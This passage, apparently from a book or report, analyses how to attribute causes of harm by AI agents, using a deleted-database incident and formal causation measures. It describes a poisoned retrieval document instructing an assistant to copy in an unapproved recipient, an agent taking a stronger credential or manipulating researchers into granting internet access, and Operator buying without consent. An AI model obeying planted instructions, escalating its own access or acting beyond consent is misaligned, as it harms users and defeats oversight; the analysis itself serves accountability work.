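Training compute and data leave their effect in the model's weights, so taking away the chips after training does not remove anything the model has learned. Developers choose both inputs, but outsiders can restrict compute much more easily than data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI chips are physical objects from a supply chain in which a few firms dominate several key steps, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. A developer cut off from advanced chips may therefore find no substitute, while one who loses a dataset can often get another copy. Removing dangerous material from the data also has an uncertain effect. Sharkey and colleagues note that a model might work out how to make a dangerous chemical from what it knows about similar, safe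 compounds, although they expect this to be harder than learning it directly.

Every output requires inference compute, the computation that runs a trained model. Whoever owns the machines can stop the model from running on them, but any adequate chips can run it, so someone who holds the weights can switch suppliers. Compute beyond the minimum allows longer runs or more copies at once, which changes how much the system gets done.

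Live data pipelines and retrieval databases supply material while the system works. The operator usually chooses the source but may not control what enters it, since a search tool can bring in pages written by strangers. Replacing a database is easier than retraining a model, and it can change what the system can do. Whether it changes the model depends on the design. In one common design, the software looks up passages and inserts them into the prompt. Sharkey and colleagues treat that database as part of the system but not of the model. In another design, called RETRO, the network learns through fine-tuning to take in the retrieved material internally, and they think it may be best to count the database among the model's parameters. They also note that an auditor can check a fixed database once but must keep checking one that grows during use.

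Besides supplying instructions and passing requests to tools, the harness can guide the model's reasoning. In Tree of Thought, for instance, one model proposes several next steps towards an answer and another evaluates them, so the system pursues only the most promising. The harness maker and the tool suppliers control most of this software, but users can often substitute their own scaffolding. A tool can also change without anyone changing the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so an output that was harmless before the change now discloses data.

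### Conditions that carry it out

Permissions and credentials determine which requests take effect. The owner of an account or resource controls them, at least in principle. Whether another credential could replace a given one depends on what else the agent can access, which the owner may not know.

Distribution and users determine how often an output occurs and what people do with it. If a system can explain how to build a biological weapon, publishing its weights makes that ability available to anyone, including people who would use it. The developer controls distribution until the weights are published, but cannot recall the copies after that. The setting also matters. Stix and colleagues contrast a military system that only scans and transliterates archival documents with one in active use for targeting. An error that would be trivial in archival work could kill someone if the system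 were used for targeting. Any single user is easy to replace when thousands have access, unless the task needs unusual skill.

When a safeguard is missing, the person who controls that condition is whoever could have added the safeguard. Sharkey and colleagues suggest safeguards that would make an agent ask a human before it goes online, spends money, starts new copies of itself or runs code. For a missing safeguard, the useful form of the replacement question is whether another safeguard would have stopped the harm anyway. If so, the missing one made no difference.

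Physical means include robots, laboratories, materials and human hands. A monitor and the person looking at it also count as an interface. These means usually belong to people with no connection to the AI system. Some are easy to replace, like an office printer, while others are scarce, like a laboratory equipped for dangerous pathogens. If a catastrophic harm requires scarce equipment, even a complete output from a model may have no effect.

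### Four questions about each condition

The distinction between enabling and modifying conditions sorts these kinds only partly. Three further questions help:

- **Does the condition act before or after the output?** Suppose an engineer records the agent's delete command and replays it exactly. A different retrieval database would make no difference to the replay, so the database acts before the output. A different credential would, so the credential acts after it.
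- **Is it general-purpose or specific to the harm?** Removing a general-purpose condition, such as electricity, also stops most of the system's harmless work.
- **Did someone supply it, or did the system find it or make it?** A supplied condition is one that somebody provided for the system's use. A found condition already existed and the system came across it. A made condition would not exist without the system's earlier outputs.

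| Kind of condition | Enables or modifies? | Before or after the output? | General or specific? | Supplied, found or made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and data | Both | Before | Compute general; some data specific | Supplied; some data made in online training |
| Inference compute | Enables; extra compute modifies | Before | General | Supplied, unless the system obtains more |
| Live data and retrieval | Modifies; enables if it provides a missing skill | Before | Either | Any of the three |
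| Tools and harness | Tools enable; the harness does both | Both | Mostly general | Supplied; sometimes made |
| Permissions and credentials | Enable | Mainly after | Depends on their scope | Any of the three |
| Distribution and users | Modify scale; enable if a person must act | Both | Mostly general | Supplied; the system may recruit people |
| Missing safeguards | Enable or modify | Either | Often specific | Left out by people, or made if the system disables a safeguard |
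| Physical means | Enable | After | From a printer to a pathogen laboratory | Usually supplied or found |

These are the usual answers, but a particular event can differ. At PocketOS, the key enabled both the output and its effect. The agent read the key in a file, which let it write a request containing the key, and Railway's interface then accepted that request. Replaying the request would show only that Railway accepted the key.

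The position of a condition affects how its contribution combines with the command's. Let R stand for a malicious document in the retrieval database, and M for the model's readiness to follow instructions it finds in documents. If the agent issues the delete command only because of the document, then D = R ∧ M, and so

L = R ∧ M ∧ P ∧ N

The document can affect the loss only through the command, so listing the two as separate contributions would count the same route twice. The credential, however, is a further requirement for the loss once the command exists.

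### A manual and a poisoned database

The attack manual in the system prompt is a simple example of a condition that acts before the output. It gives the AI system a skill that the model alone may lack. If the prompt counts as part of the system, then the system has the capability, but that doesn't tell us where the capability came from. The operator may have put the manual in the prompt, a user may have pasted it into the conversation, or the agent may have downloaded it while working. The attack command could be the same in all three cases. If the agent downloaded the manual, the skill was already among its reachable capabilities, and a test without internet access would have missed it. The manual's presence doesn't show that the model contributed little, because a weaker model might not be able to use it.

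A poisoned retrieval database also raises a question of authority. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to send a report to an approved contact at a partner organisation. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, but a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are in the model's context and can influence its output. The directory only identifies a recipient the user has already approved, whereas following the document's instruction would disclose the report to someone nobody has approved. If the assistant copies in Bob, the document helped cause the disclosure without authorizing it.

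Making the source's answer shorter does not solve this. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer contains little information, yet it can determine whether confidential data leave the organisation. The important question is whether the source has the authority to approve the release.

The database is part of the AI system, so the statement "the AI system sent the report to Bob" is true, but it is not much help in preventing a recurrence. The model's developer can blame the malicious document (R above), and the operator can blame the model's readiness to follow it (M). Testing the same model with a clean database, and another model with the poisoned one, would show whether both claims hold.

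### Scripts that run later

Suppose the coding agent writes a script instead of issuing the delete command. Once a week, the script deletes every file more than thirty days old from a temporary folder. An engineer later moves some old customer records into that folder, and the script deletes them on its next run. The model may not have run since it wrote the script.

The system produced the script's text directly. The script's later run is an effect that also needed a scheduler, a permission and the engineer's move. The script is therefore a condition that the system created. It is hard to say how long it should still count as the system's work.

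A rule that ends attribution when the agent's session closes would be easy to apply but absurd in some cases. An agent could schedule a destructive command to run an hour later, after the session had closed, and the loss would not be attributed to it. A rule that attributes everything that follows from an output to the system would still treat a script as the agent's work after three engineers had rewritten it.

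It seems better to set no time limit and to ask whether the system wrote the part of the text that produced the effect, since the passage of time doesn't change who wrote it. If an engineer later changes thirty days to one day in the script, and the script deletes a two-day-old file, the engineer wrote the harmful part. Each run of an unchanged script is still an effect of the system's output.

This rule identifies the source of the script but does not show that the script was faulty. In the example, the folder held only temporary files when the agent wrote the script, so the engineer's move explains more of the loss than the script does. If the script had instead named the customer records and a date for deleting them, the run would have done exactly what the output specified, and the delay would only have given people time to notice.

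The script is still a cause after a human reviews it. Even if an engineer reads it and decides to keep it, the records would have survived without the script. The decision to keep it is another cause, and the engineer may have to answer for that decision. Silence is weaker evidence that someone chose to keep the script, because an unreviewed script may have stayed in use only because nobody knew it was there.

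### Sub-agents and self-made harnesses

Some agents start others to do part of a task. The instruction that starts a sub-agent is the parent's direct output, while the sub-agent's own output comes from a separate run, even if both use the same model. When one harness runs them together, a customer can reasonably treat them as one AI system, but an engineer looking for the fault has to distinguish between them.

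Zhou and Zhang show why with an agent permitted to buy one item. It delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, each of which may buy one, and together they buy two without exceeding their individual limits. Neither sub-agent's output contains an error on its own. The parent has divided the task badly, and the system lacks a shared record in which a sub-agent must reserve the purchase before making it. A sub-agent can also keep working after its parent has changed the plan, so its later outputs may serve a task that no longer exists.

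Agents can also pass work to people. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a sub-agent or a worker hired through an online marketplace receive no more permission than the original principal (the person or institution the agent acts for) intended to give. It also recommends that every handoff preserve a record of the chain from that principal to whoever finally acts. Without that record, an investigator may be unable to tell which output led to a purchase or a deletion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests separate permissions for what an agent may pass on to others, since an agent can be competent at a task without being able to judge whether another agent is trustworthy.

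Other agents change the conditions for their own next outputs. Shajari (2026) discusses several such research systems in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. One of them, Continual Harness, lets an agent revise its own prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory as it works. Another, Harness-Zero, trains the behaviour that a specialised harness produces into the model's weights and then removes the harness, so a condition can become part of the model.

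With such systems, whether a note in the agent's memory is an output or a condition depends on the time in question. The note was an output when the agent wrote it, and has been a condition of everything the agent emitted afterwards. It may also have begun as someone else's text, which the agent summarised and saved. An investigator therefore needs the prompt and memory as they stood at the time of the event, with a record of where each part came from. Testing the model as the vendor shipped it could miss the cause.

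### Access the system obtained

In the original equation, P is true because the company gave the agent a broad credential. Suppose instead that the agent starts with a read-only credential. Let K stand for a stronger key within its reach and G for the agent's decision to take and use it, expressed in a tool request. Then P = K ∧ G, and

L = D ∧ K ∧ G ∧ N

Two of the agent's outputs are now but-for causes of the loss. This weakens the claim that a bad credential, not the agent, caused the data loss, because the credential was available for the deletion only because of something the agent did. But K is still in the equation, and a person created that key and left it where the agent could find it. PocketOS fits this pattern, since the agent found its access rather than creating it.

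An agent can be the source of its access in a stronger sense. Stix and colleagues point out that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The new account is a condition the agent made, although the tool it used to create the account was supplied.

A system can also gain access by persuading people. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can communicate only with researchers, through a terminal. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its reachable capabilities would therefore be large even before that conversation, while its contextual capabilities were still small. This hypothetical system is much more capable than those of 2023, but it is easy to imagine less dramatic versions of the scenario in an ordinary office.

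For instance, the coding agent might ask an employee for broader access. If the agent accurately says that the access would let it delete storage volumes, an employee who agrees has knowingly accepted that possibility. If it asks only for "access to finish the clean-up", the employee may not know that deletion is possible. The request and the employee's agreement are but-for causes of the access in both cases. But only the accurate request gives the employee a fair chance to weigh the risk, which affects responsibility more than causation.

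These cases also make it harder to compare models under the same conditions. Sharkey and colleagues treat capabilities and affordances as separate dimensions, but expect the two may become correlated in highly capable systems, because such systems are more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves elsewhere. A test can hold two models' access constant only by preventing them from gaining more, so it will miss any difference in their ability to do so. Whether to fix access therefore depends on whether the test is meant to study what a model does with its access or how it gets that access.

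### Able to and allowed to

The PocketOS key gave the agent technical permission to do things it had no formal permission to do. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference between ability and authorization with a social media site. A system may be able to reach the site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it can't reach the site. Their example treats permission partly as a technical control, whereas a written staff policy would not by itself stop the system from publishing.

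They also mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained the agent to ask for consent before buying anything. Operator had the technical means to buy but not the user's consent, so the completed purchase shows only that it had the means.

One common reason for such gaps is that a rule loses detail on its way into a credential. In Zhou and Zhang's example of the report, the user permits the assistant to send one approved summary to Alice. The system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly, finds it valid and would deliver anything to anyone. Let A stand for the set of effects that the approved policy allows, and E for the set that the credentials and checks let through, described in the same terms. The restriction survives if

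E ⊆ A

meaning that everything the controls let through is something the policy allows. Here A contains one message to Alice, while E contains every message the service could send, so the condition fails. The reverse is not required. Controls that block some permitted messages are inconvenient, but they do not authorize anything new.

Authorization can also lapse while access stays the same. Shajari describes a trading agent that places an order in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the firm's system to reduce the agent's trading limit. The order may now exceed the agent's authority, even though the model, the credential and the written policy have not changed. Shajari proposes attaching a version number to each authorization, so that an order approved under version 41 fails once version 42 is in force. The tests covered only simulated trading, and the protection depends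 on a check at the point where the order takes effect. Zhou and Zhang note that cancelling a credential after a service has accepted a request does not by itself cancel the request.

Whether the agent was able to delete the database is therefore a separate question from whether it was allowed to. The working credential explains how the command took effect, but it does not show that the agent was authorized. To show that, the company would need to find someone who had the power to permit that deletion, had permitted it, and whose permission was still in force. Likewise, a rule against deletion does not show that the agent was unable to delete the database, and breaking the rule does not make the agent's command any more of a but-for cause.

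Sometimes more than one party's permission is relevant. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet assistant carries out tasks for users on Amazon's website despite Amazon's objections to such agents. The law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) summarises the district court's preliminary finding that an agent's continued access might be unlawful if the website forbids it, even with the user's permission. An appeals court vacated the resulting injunction in August 2026. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers within the meaning of the federal anti-hacking statute. They limited the ruling to that statute's concept of access, a similar California law and the facts before them, and added that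 Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. A user's consent to an agent therefore does not by itself establish that the website's owner has also consented.

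## Finding the causes of a single event

The but-for test worked for the deleted database because the loss required all three factors. It fails when something else would have caused the same loss anyway. If another agent had sent the same delete command a second later, the company would have lost the data even without the original command, so the agent that actually deleted the data would not count as a cause under the test. Firms that run many agents on shared systems with overlapping credentials can expect such cases. Computer scientists have written definitions of causation to handle them, along with scores meant to measure how much each factor mattered.

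### A model of the event

These definitions start from a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. The equations determine the values of the endogenous variables, while the values of the exogenous variables come from outside the model. In the example of the deleted database, D, P, N and L are endogenous, and each is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). One exogenous variable represents whatever led the agent to send the command, the administrator to issue the credential and everyone to neglect the backup. The equation for the loss is L = D ∧ P ∧ N, as before.

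The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. The values of D, P and N determine L, but a loss from another source, such as a flood, would not change whether the agent sent a command. To find what would have happened with a narrower credential, an investigator replaces the equation for P with P = 0, keeps the others and solves again, which gives L = 0. This step is called an intervention, and it gives the phrase "without the credential" an exact meaning.

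The choice of variables affects which causes an analysis can find. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, hold that no choice is uniquely right, but that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there is an objective fact about which equations connect them. A factor without a variable cannot be a cause in the model. In their example, a model of a forest fire has variables for lightning and a dropped match but none for unattended campfires, so nobody could use it to attribute the fire to a campfire. Similarly, the database model has no variable for the harness, so no analysis of that model could find a fault in the harness.

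### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again, and the 2015 version is the one used here unless another is named. Let X be the candidate cause, which may be one variable or several, x its actual value and φ the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

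- **AC1:** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and a different value x′ for X, such that φ would not have happened if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
- **AC3:** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

The delete command meets all three conditions. The agent sent it and the company lost the data, so AC1 holds. With W empty, AC2 is the but-for test, and changing D to 0 prevents the loss. AC3 holds because D is a single variable. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from a cause. Without it, "the agent sent the command and greeted the user" would also count as a cause.

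Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition. P and N are therefore causes as well, so the definition doesn't separate the cause from the enabling conditions. Its advantage is that W lets an investigator hold part of what happened fixed while changing something else. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

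### Two commands for one volume

Suppose two agents work on the same server, both with credentials that allow deletion, and nobody has made a backup. Each sends a command to delete the customer volume. Agent 1's command arrives a second earlier and deletes the volume. Agent 2's command returns an error because the volume no longer exists. This is a case of preemption. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first.

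Let D₁ and D₂ stand for the two commands, and let E₁ and E₂ mean that the command of Agent 1 or Agent 2 actually deletes the volume. Then

E₁ = D₁

E₂ = D₂ ∧ ¬E₁

L = E₁ ∨ E₂

The actual values are D₁ = D₂ = E₁ = L = 1 and E₂ = 0. Agent 1's command is not a but-for cause, because if D₁ changes to 0, E₂ becomes 1 and the data are still lost. But AC2 also allows W to contain E₂, so E₂ can stay at its actual value of 0 while D₁ changes to 0. Neither command then deletes the volume and L = 0, so Agent 1's command is an actual cause. Agent 2's command is not an actual cause, because if D₂ changes to 0, Agent 1 still deletes the volume, whichever other variables keep their actual values.

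This result depends on including E₁ and E₂. In a model with only L = D₁ ∨ D₂, the two commands are interchangeable. The extra variables record which command removed the volume. That information would normally be in the host's logs, whereas the two agents' requests might be identical.

Suppose the host collects deletion requests and carries them out together at midnight, and both agents' requests are in the same batch. Neither comes first, so L = D₁ ∨ D₂ is a fair model. This is overdetermination, in which each of two factors would have been enough. Removing one request doesn't change the outcome, and there is no further variable to hold fixed. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the pair of requests, and each request is only part of a cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each request is a cause by itself, because they also let W take values it did not actually have, such as D₂ = 0.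 Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his 2015 version, so the disagreement is partly about terminology. On either reading, neither agent's vendor can use the other agent's request to show that its own agent played no causal part.

Letting W take other values creates problems in other cases. In an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner with his own gun. The 2001 version counts A loading the gun as a cause of the death, since it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version added a condition to exclude this result. The 2015 version avoids it more simply, because B did not in fact fire. Similarly, an AI agent might copy a powerful key into a shared folder where nobody uses it, while another agent destroys the data with its own credential. Copying the key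 would be dangerous, but it would not be a cause of this loss.

More troublingly, extra variables can favour one of two symmetrical factors. In the midnight case, let B mean that Agent 2's request is the only one in the batch, so that B = ¬D₁ ∧ D₂ and L = D₁ ∨ B. This model agrees with the simpler one about when the data survive. But B is actually 0, and if it is held at 0, removing Agent 1's request saves the data. Agent 1's request therefore counts as a cause, while Agent 2's is not even part of one. Halpern gives the same construction for a forest fire with lightning and an arsonist, and considers it a merit because the choice of variables reflects what the modeller wants to know. In a dispute, it is a reason for caution, because Agent 2's vendor could propose this model and Agent 1's vendor its mirror image, and both sets of equations would be correct. A finding about the cause therefore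 needs a justification for its choice of variables, preferably evidence that each one describes a separate event on the server.

Contributions can also differ in size. Halpern imagines that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, the two companies together are the cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition, since A's pollutant kills the fish whatever B does. Halpern is not sure this is the right answer, because courts typically want to treat B as a contributor. Two agents that fill a disk until the server crashes would raise the same difficulty.

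### Degree of responsibility

Under all of these versions, a factor either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a score. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Any other factor scores

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the effect depended on this factor. The score uses the 2001 version of the definition, in which such changes are allowed. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters scores 1.

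In the original database case, D, P and N all score 1, because the loss already depends on each of them. The scores measure how close each factor came to being decisive, not its share of the loss.

Suppose the agent holds two credentials, P₁ and P₂, and either would allow the deletion:

L = D ∧ (P₁ ∨ P₂) ∧ N

The command and the missing backup still score 1. Each credential scores 1/2, because it makes a difference only if someone removes the other. With ten such credentials, each would score 1/10. If anything, the duplicates have made the company harder to protect, because revoking one credential no longer stops the deletion. An engineer who used the scores to decide what to fix would leave the credentials until last.

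Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to check a system's fault tolerance. If no component has a high degree of responsibility for an outcome, the outcome can survive the failure of any one of them. This is desirable when the outcome is a working service, but when the outcome is the destruction of data, a low score for each credential means that the data would still have been destroyed if any one credential had been missing. One remedy is to add a variable for permission as a whole, P = P₁ ∨ P₂, which scores 1 while each credential still scores 1/2.

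In the preemption case, the score depends on which imaginary situations the modeller accepts. Agent 1's command scores 1 if E₂ can stay at 0, its actual value, because this doesn't count as a change. But the resulting situation is odd, because Agent 2 sends a valid command to an intact volume and nothing happens. Chockler and Halpern let a modeller exclude such unreasonable situations. The score then falls to 1/2, because Agent 2's command must also be removed.

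The degree of responsibility assumes that the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame averages it over the situations a person considered possible before acting. Suppose an administrator who is about to issue the broad credential sees a one in twenty chance that the agent will send a destructive command while there is no backup. The credential's degree of responsibility would be 1 in those situations and 0 in the rest, so the administrator's degree of blame is 1/20. If he has no idea that the credential can delete anything, as Crane described his own position at PocketOS, his degree of blame is 0. It could be much higher if it were calculated from what he should have known, and Chockler and Halpern leave it to the courts to decide which state of knowledge matters. They also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which seem necessary for a moral judgment.

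### Shares that add up

People who dispute a loss often want percentages that add up to 100. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, provides them. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), its original purpose was to fairly divide a surplus that several producers had earned together.

Imagine that the factors arrive one at a time, in random order. A factor's marginal contribution is the change in the outcome when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders. For n factors,

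φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of factors that does not include i. Here v(S) is 1 if the factors in S are enough to produce the loss and 0 if they are not. With D, P and N there are six orders, and the loss always occurs when the last factor arrives. Each factor is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

The method has a strong mathematical justification. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value has all of these properties: the shares add up to the total effect; a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing; factors that always contribute equally get equal shares; and a factor's share depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise. But the proof takes the list of factors as given, and people often disagree about which factors belong on it.

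When every factor is necessary, each one's Shapley value is one divided by the number of factors listed. Suppose the agent had permission to delete only because an administrator issued the credential and a server setting accepted it. If the investigator lists these two steps separately, there are four necessary factors instead of three, and the command's share falls from 1/3 to 1/4, although the event is the same. The agent's vendor could reduce that share further by listing the electricity supply and the network connection.

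Adding a redundant credential, by contrast, reduces the share assigned to the credentials as a group. If either of two credentials would suffice, the four factors can arrive in 24 orders. P₁ completes the set only if D and N arrive before it and P₂ arrives after it, which happens in two orders, so its share is 1/12. P₂ also gets 1/12, while D and N get 5/12 each. Together, the two credentials account for 1/6 of the loss, half of what a single credential would account for. With ten credentials, their combined share would be 1/66.

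| How the investigator lists the factors | Command: degree of responsibility | Command: Shapley share | Each permission factor: degree of responsibility | Each permission factor: Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Permission split into two necessary steps | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two credentials, either sufficient | 1 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Ten credentials, any one sufficient | 1 | 65/132 | 1/10 | 1/660 |

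The missing backup has the same values as the command in every row. Splitting a necessary step doesn't change the degree of responsibility, but duplicating a credential lowers both measures. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* suggests that a measure of responsibility can still rank events by causal relevance, even though its exact number may mean little. But duplication can also change the ranking, because in the table the command ties with a single credential and scores well above either of two duplicate credentials.

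Grouping the factors by who controls them would help. If one company controls all the credentials, they count as a single factor, and the company cannot reduce its share by issuing more. The shares then return to 1/3 each. But three parties who each control one necessary factor will always get a third each, however careless or careful they were, so a court can learn very little from the figure. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) raises a related objection, that Shapley shares may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a joint task. A coding agent that does most of the work on a project could get most of the blame if the project fails, on that basis alone.

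### Adding a ranking of normality

People judge some cases differently even though their equations have the same form. Suppose an engineer installs a filter that blocks delete commands, no agent sends one that day, and the data survive. The data survive (S) if no agent sends a delete command (¬D) or if the filter is in place (G), so S = ¬D ∨ G. This has the same form as the midnight batch, since either the filter or the absence of a command would have been enough. Under the 2005 definition, the filter is a cause of the data's survival, because it would have mattered if an agent had sent a command. Most people would say that the filter prevented nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned.

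They solve this by adding a ranking of possible worlds to the model. A world is an assignment of values to the endogenous variables, and s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Two worlds may also be incomparable. A witness is a world that shows that the effect depends on a factor. Under the revised definition, which builds on the 2005 version, a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. If several factors pass this test, those with more normal witnesses are better causes.

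For the filter, the witness is a world in which an agent sends a delete command and there is no filter. The command makes this world less normal than the actual one, but the absence of a filter makes it more normal, since filters are unusual. Halpern and Hitchcock treat two such worlds as incomparable in normality, so the filter does not count as a cause. The same reasoning should apply when a vendor credits its safeguard with preventing an attack that nobody attempted.

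The ranking also separates the delete command from the credential. Written in the order (D, P, N, L), the actual world is (1, 1, 1, 1). The witness for the command is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the witness for the credential is (1, 0, 1, 0). At a company where broad credentials are standard and destructive commands are rare, the ranking is

(0, 1, 1, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 1, 1) ≻ (1, 0, 1, 0)

where ≻ means "strictly more normal than". The command is a cause and the credential is not. If a company rule against broad credentials sets what is normal instead, the credential's witness moves above the actual world and the credential becomes a cause too. Someone who always treats absences as more normal than actions will never count the missing backup as a cause, even if making one was somebody's job.

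People's judgments followed this pattern in a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe. In the study's scenario, administrative assistants may take a receptionist's pens, but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, leaving the receptionist without a pen for an important message. The problem would not have occurred without both actions. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the statement that the assistant did.

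Justin Sytsma and colleagues repeated the study on a scale from 1 to 7, and the professor averaged 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different. A company's rule against broad credentials might therefore make observers less inclined to blame the agent's command, even if the agent behaves the same way.

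The ranking comes from outside the equations. An engineer can test whether a narrower credential would have blocked the command, but no test on the server can determine whether broad credentials are normal. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the ranking makes judgments of actual causation partly subjective and dependent on context. In their view, the equations are objective, and people can still give reasons for or against a ranking, as a lawyer would in court. This division is reasonable if an investigator states the ranking separately, because otherwise a judgment about how a company should manage its credentials can look like a technical finding.

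The norms behind the ranking also have to be clear before anyone judges the cause. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule like "don't cause problems" is no use, since nobody can tell who broke it without first deciding who caused the problem. An instruction never to send delete commands to production volumes avoids this defect, which an instruction not to cause data loss would have.

### Effects through other agents and through the environment

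In longer tasks, one action can affect what other agents and people do for many steps. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits an action's effect into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through the environment.

One method starts from a complete record of one run, including the state of the environment and every agent's action at each step. It estimates how the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted differently at one step. It does this by inferring which chance factors could have produced the record, changing the action, and running the model again with the same chance factors. The results are averaged over 100 samples of those factors.

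Let x be the actual action and x′ the alternative. Let Y(a, b) be the expected outcome if the agent takes action a at the chosen step, while every later decision is what it would have been after action b. The total effect of choosing x′ instead of x is then

Y(x′, x′) − Y(x, x) = [Y(x, x′) − Y(x, x)] + [Y(x′, x′) − Y(x, x′)]

The first bracket is the effect through later decisions, including the agent's own. Everyone behaves as if the action had been different, but the environment receives the original action. The second bracket is the effect through the environment. Its two terms have the same later decisions and differ only in the action itself.

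The main example is a simulation of a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. In one run, the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had about an 82 per cent chance of success. Of this effect, 45.6 per cent passed through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 54.4 per cent through changes in the patient's condition.

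Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the part of the effect due to later decisions among the agents. They divide the environmental part among the states at different steps, according to how much knowing each state would reduce uncertainty about that part. In their example, nearly all of the environmental part went to the patient's state at step 13. They also suggest using the result to assign blame. A clinician could be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond to the change. Excluding the AI's responses would leave the clinician with 73.5 per cent of the blame for the action at step 10.

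For a wider test, they generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they calculated the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, the sum differed from the joint effect by as much as 95 per cent. The Shapley shares add up to the joint effect by construction, so their doing so is not evidence that the division is right. Better evidence is that the clinician's share of the effect through later decisions fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

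In the other experiment, two software actors followed a language model's instructions to collect and deliver objects on a simple grid. The researchers forced one actor to pick up a green object instead of a pink one. The language model responded with a new instruction to deliver it to the green location, and the actor did so. The language model's share of the effect was still zero, and the actor's share was all of the part that passed through later decisions. The language model could not move anything on the grid directly, so its new instruction had an effect only if the actor's behaviour also changed.

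When an AI system's direct output is text, its share can depend on how the event is modeled. In the sepsis simulation, the AI's recommendation took effect unless the clinician stopped it, so the AI could receive the whole share. On the grid, the language model's instruction took effect only through another agent's action, so the model received no share. A coding agent's delete command could be treated either way. If the harness is modeled as part of the environment, the agent gets the credit or blame for what the harness carries out. If the harness, or an employee who pastes the command into a terminal, is modeled as another agent, the share goes to the harness or the employee. An output with a share of zero may therefore still have been a cause.

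The order of the calculation also matters when both parts are necessary. Suppose a different action early in a task would have created a backup and also led another agent to try to restore the data from it. Recovery requires both the backup and the attempt. The method first considers the attempt without the backup, so Y(x, x′) = 0 and it assigns the whole effect to the environment. If it first considered the backup without the attempt, it would assign the whole effect to the other agent's behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues show on the grid that the two parts do not add up to the total if each is measured separately from the actual run. Their formula solves this by fixing an order, but a different order would be equally valid arithmetically.

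The method also relies on assumptions that no one can confirm from a log. Two causal models can assign the same probability to everything observable but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. Triantafyllou and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the chance factors are independent and that each variable responds to its own chance factor in a consistent direction. They acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice.

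They also used simulators that they could rerun as often as they liked. Even on the small grid, the language model took up more than 90 per cent of the time for each alternative run. After a real deletion, investigators may have no simulator of the company's systems, and the same model given the same context may not produce the same command twice.

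## Measuring the model's contribution across many trials

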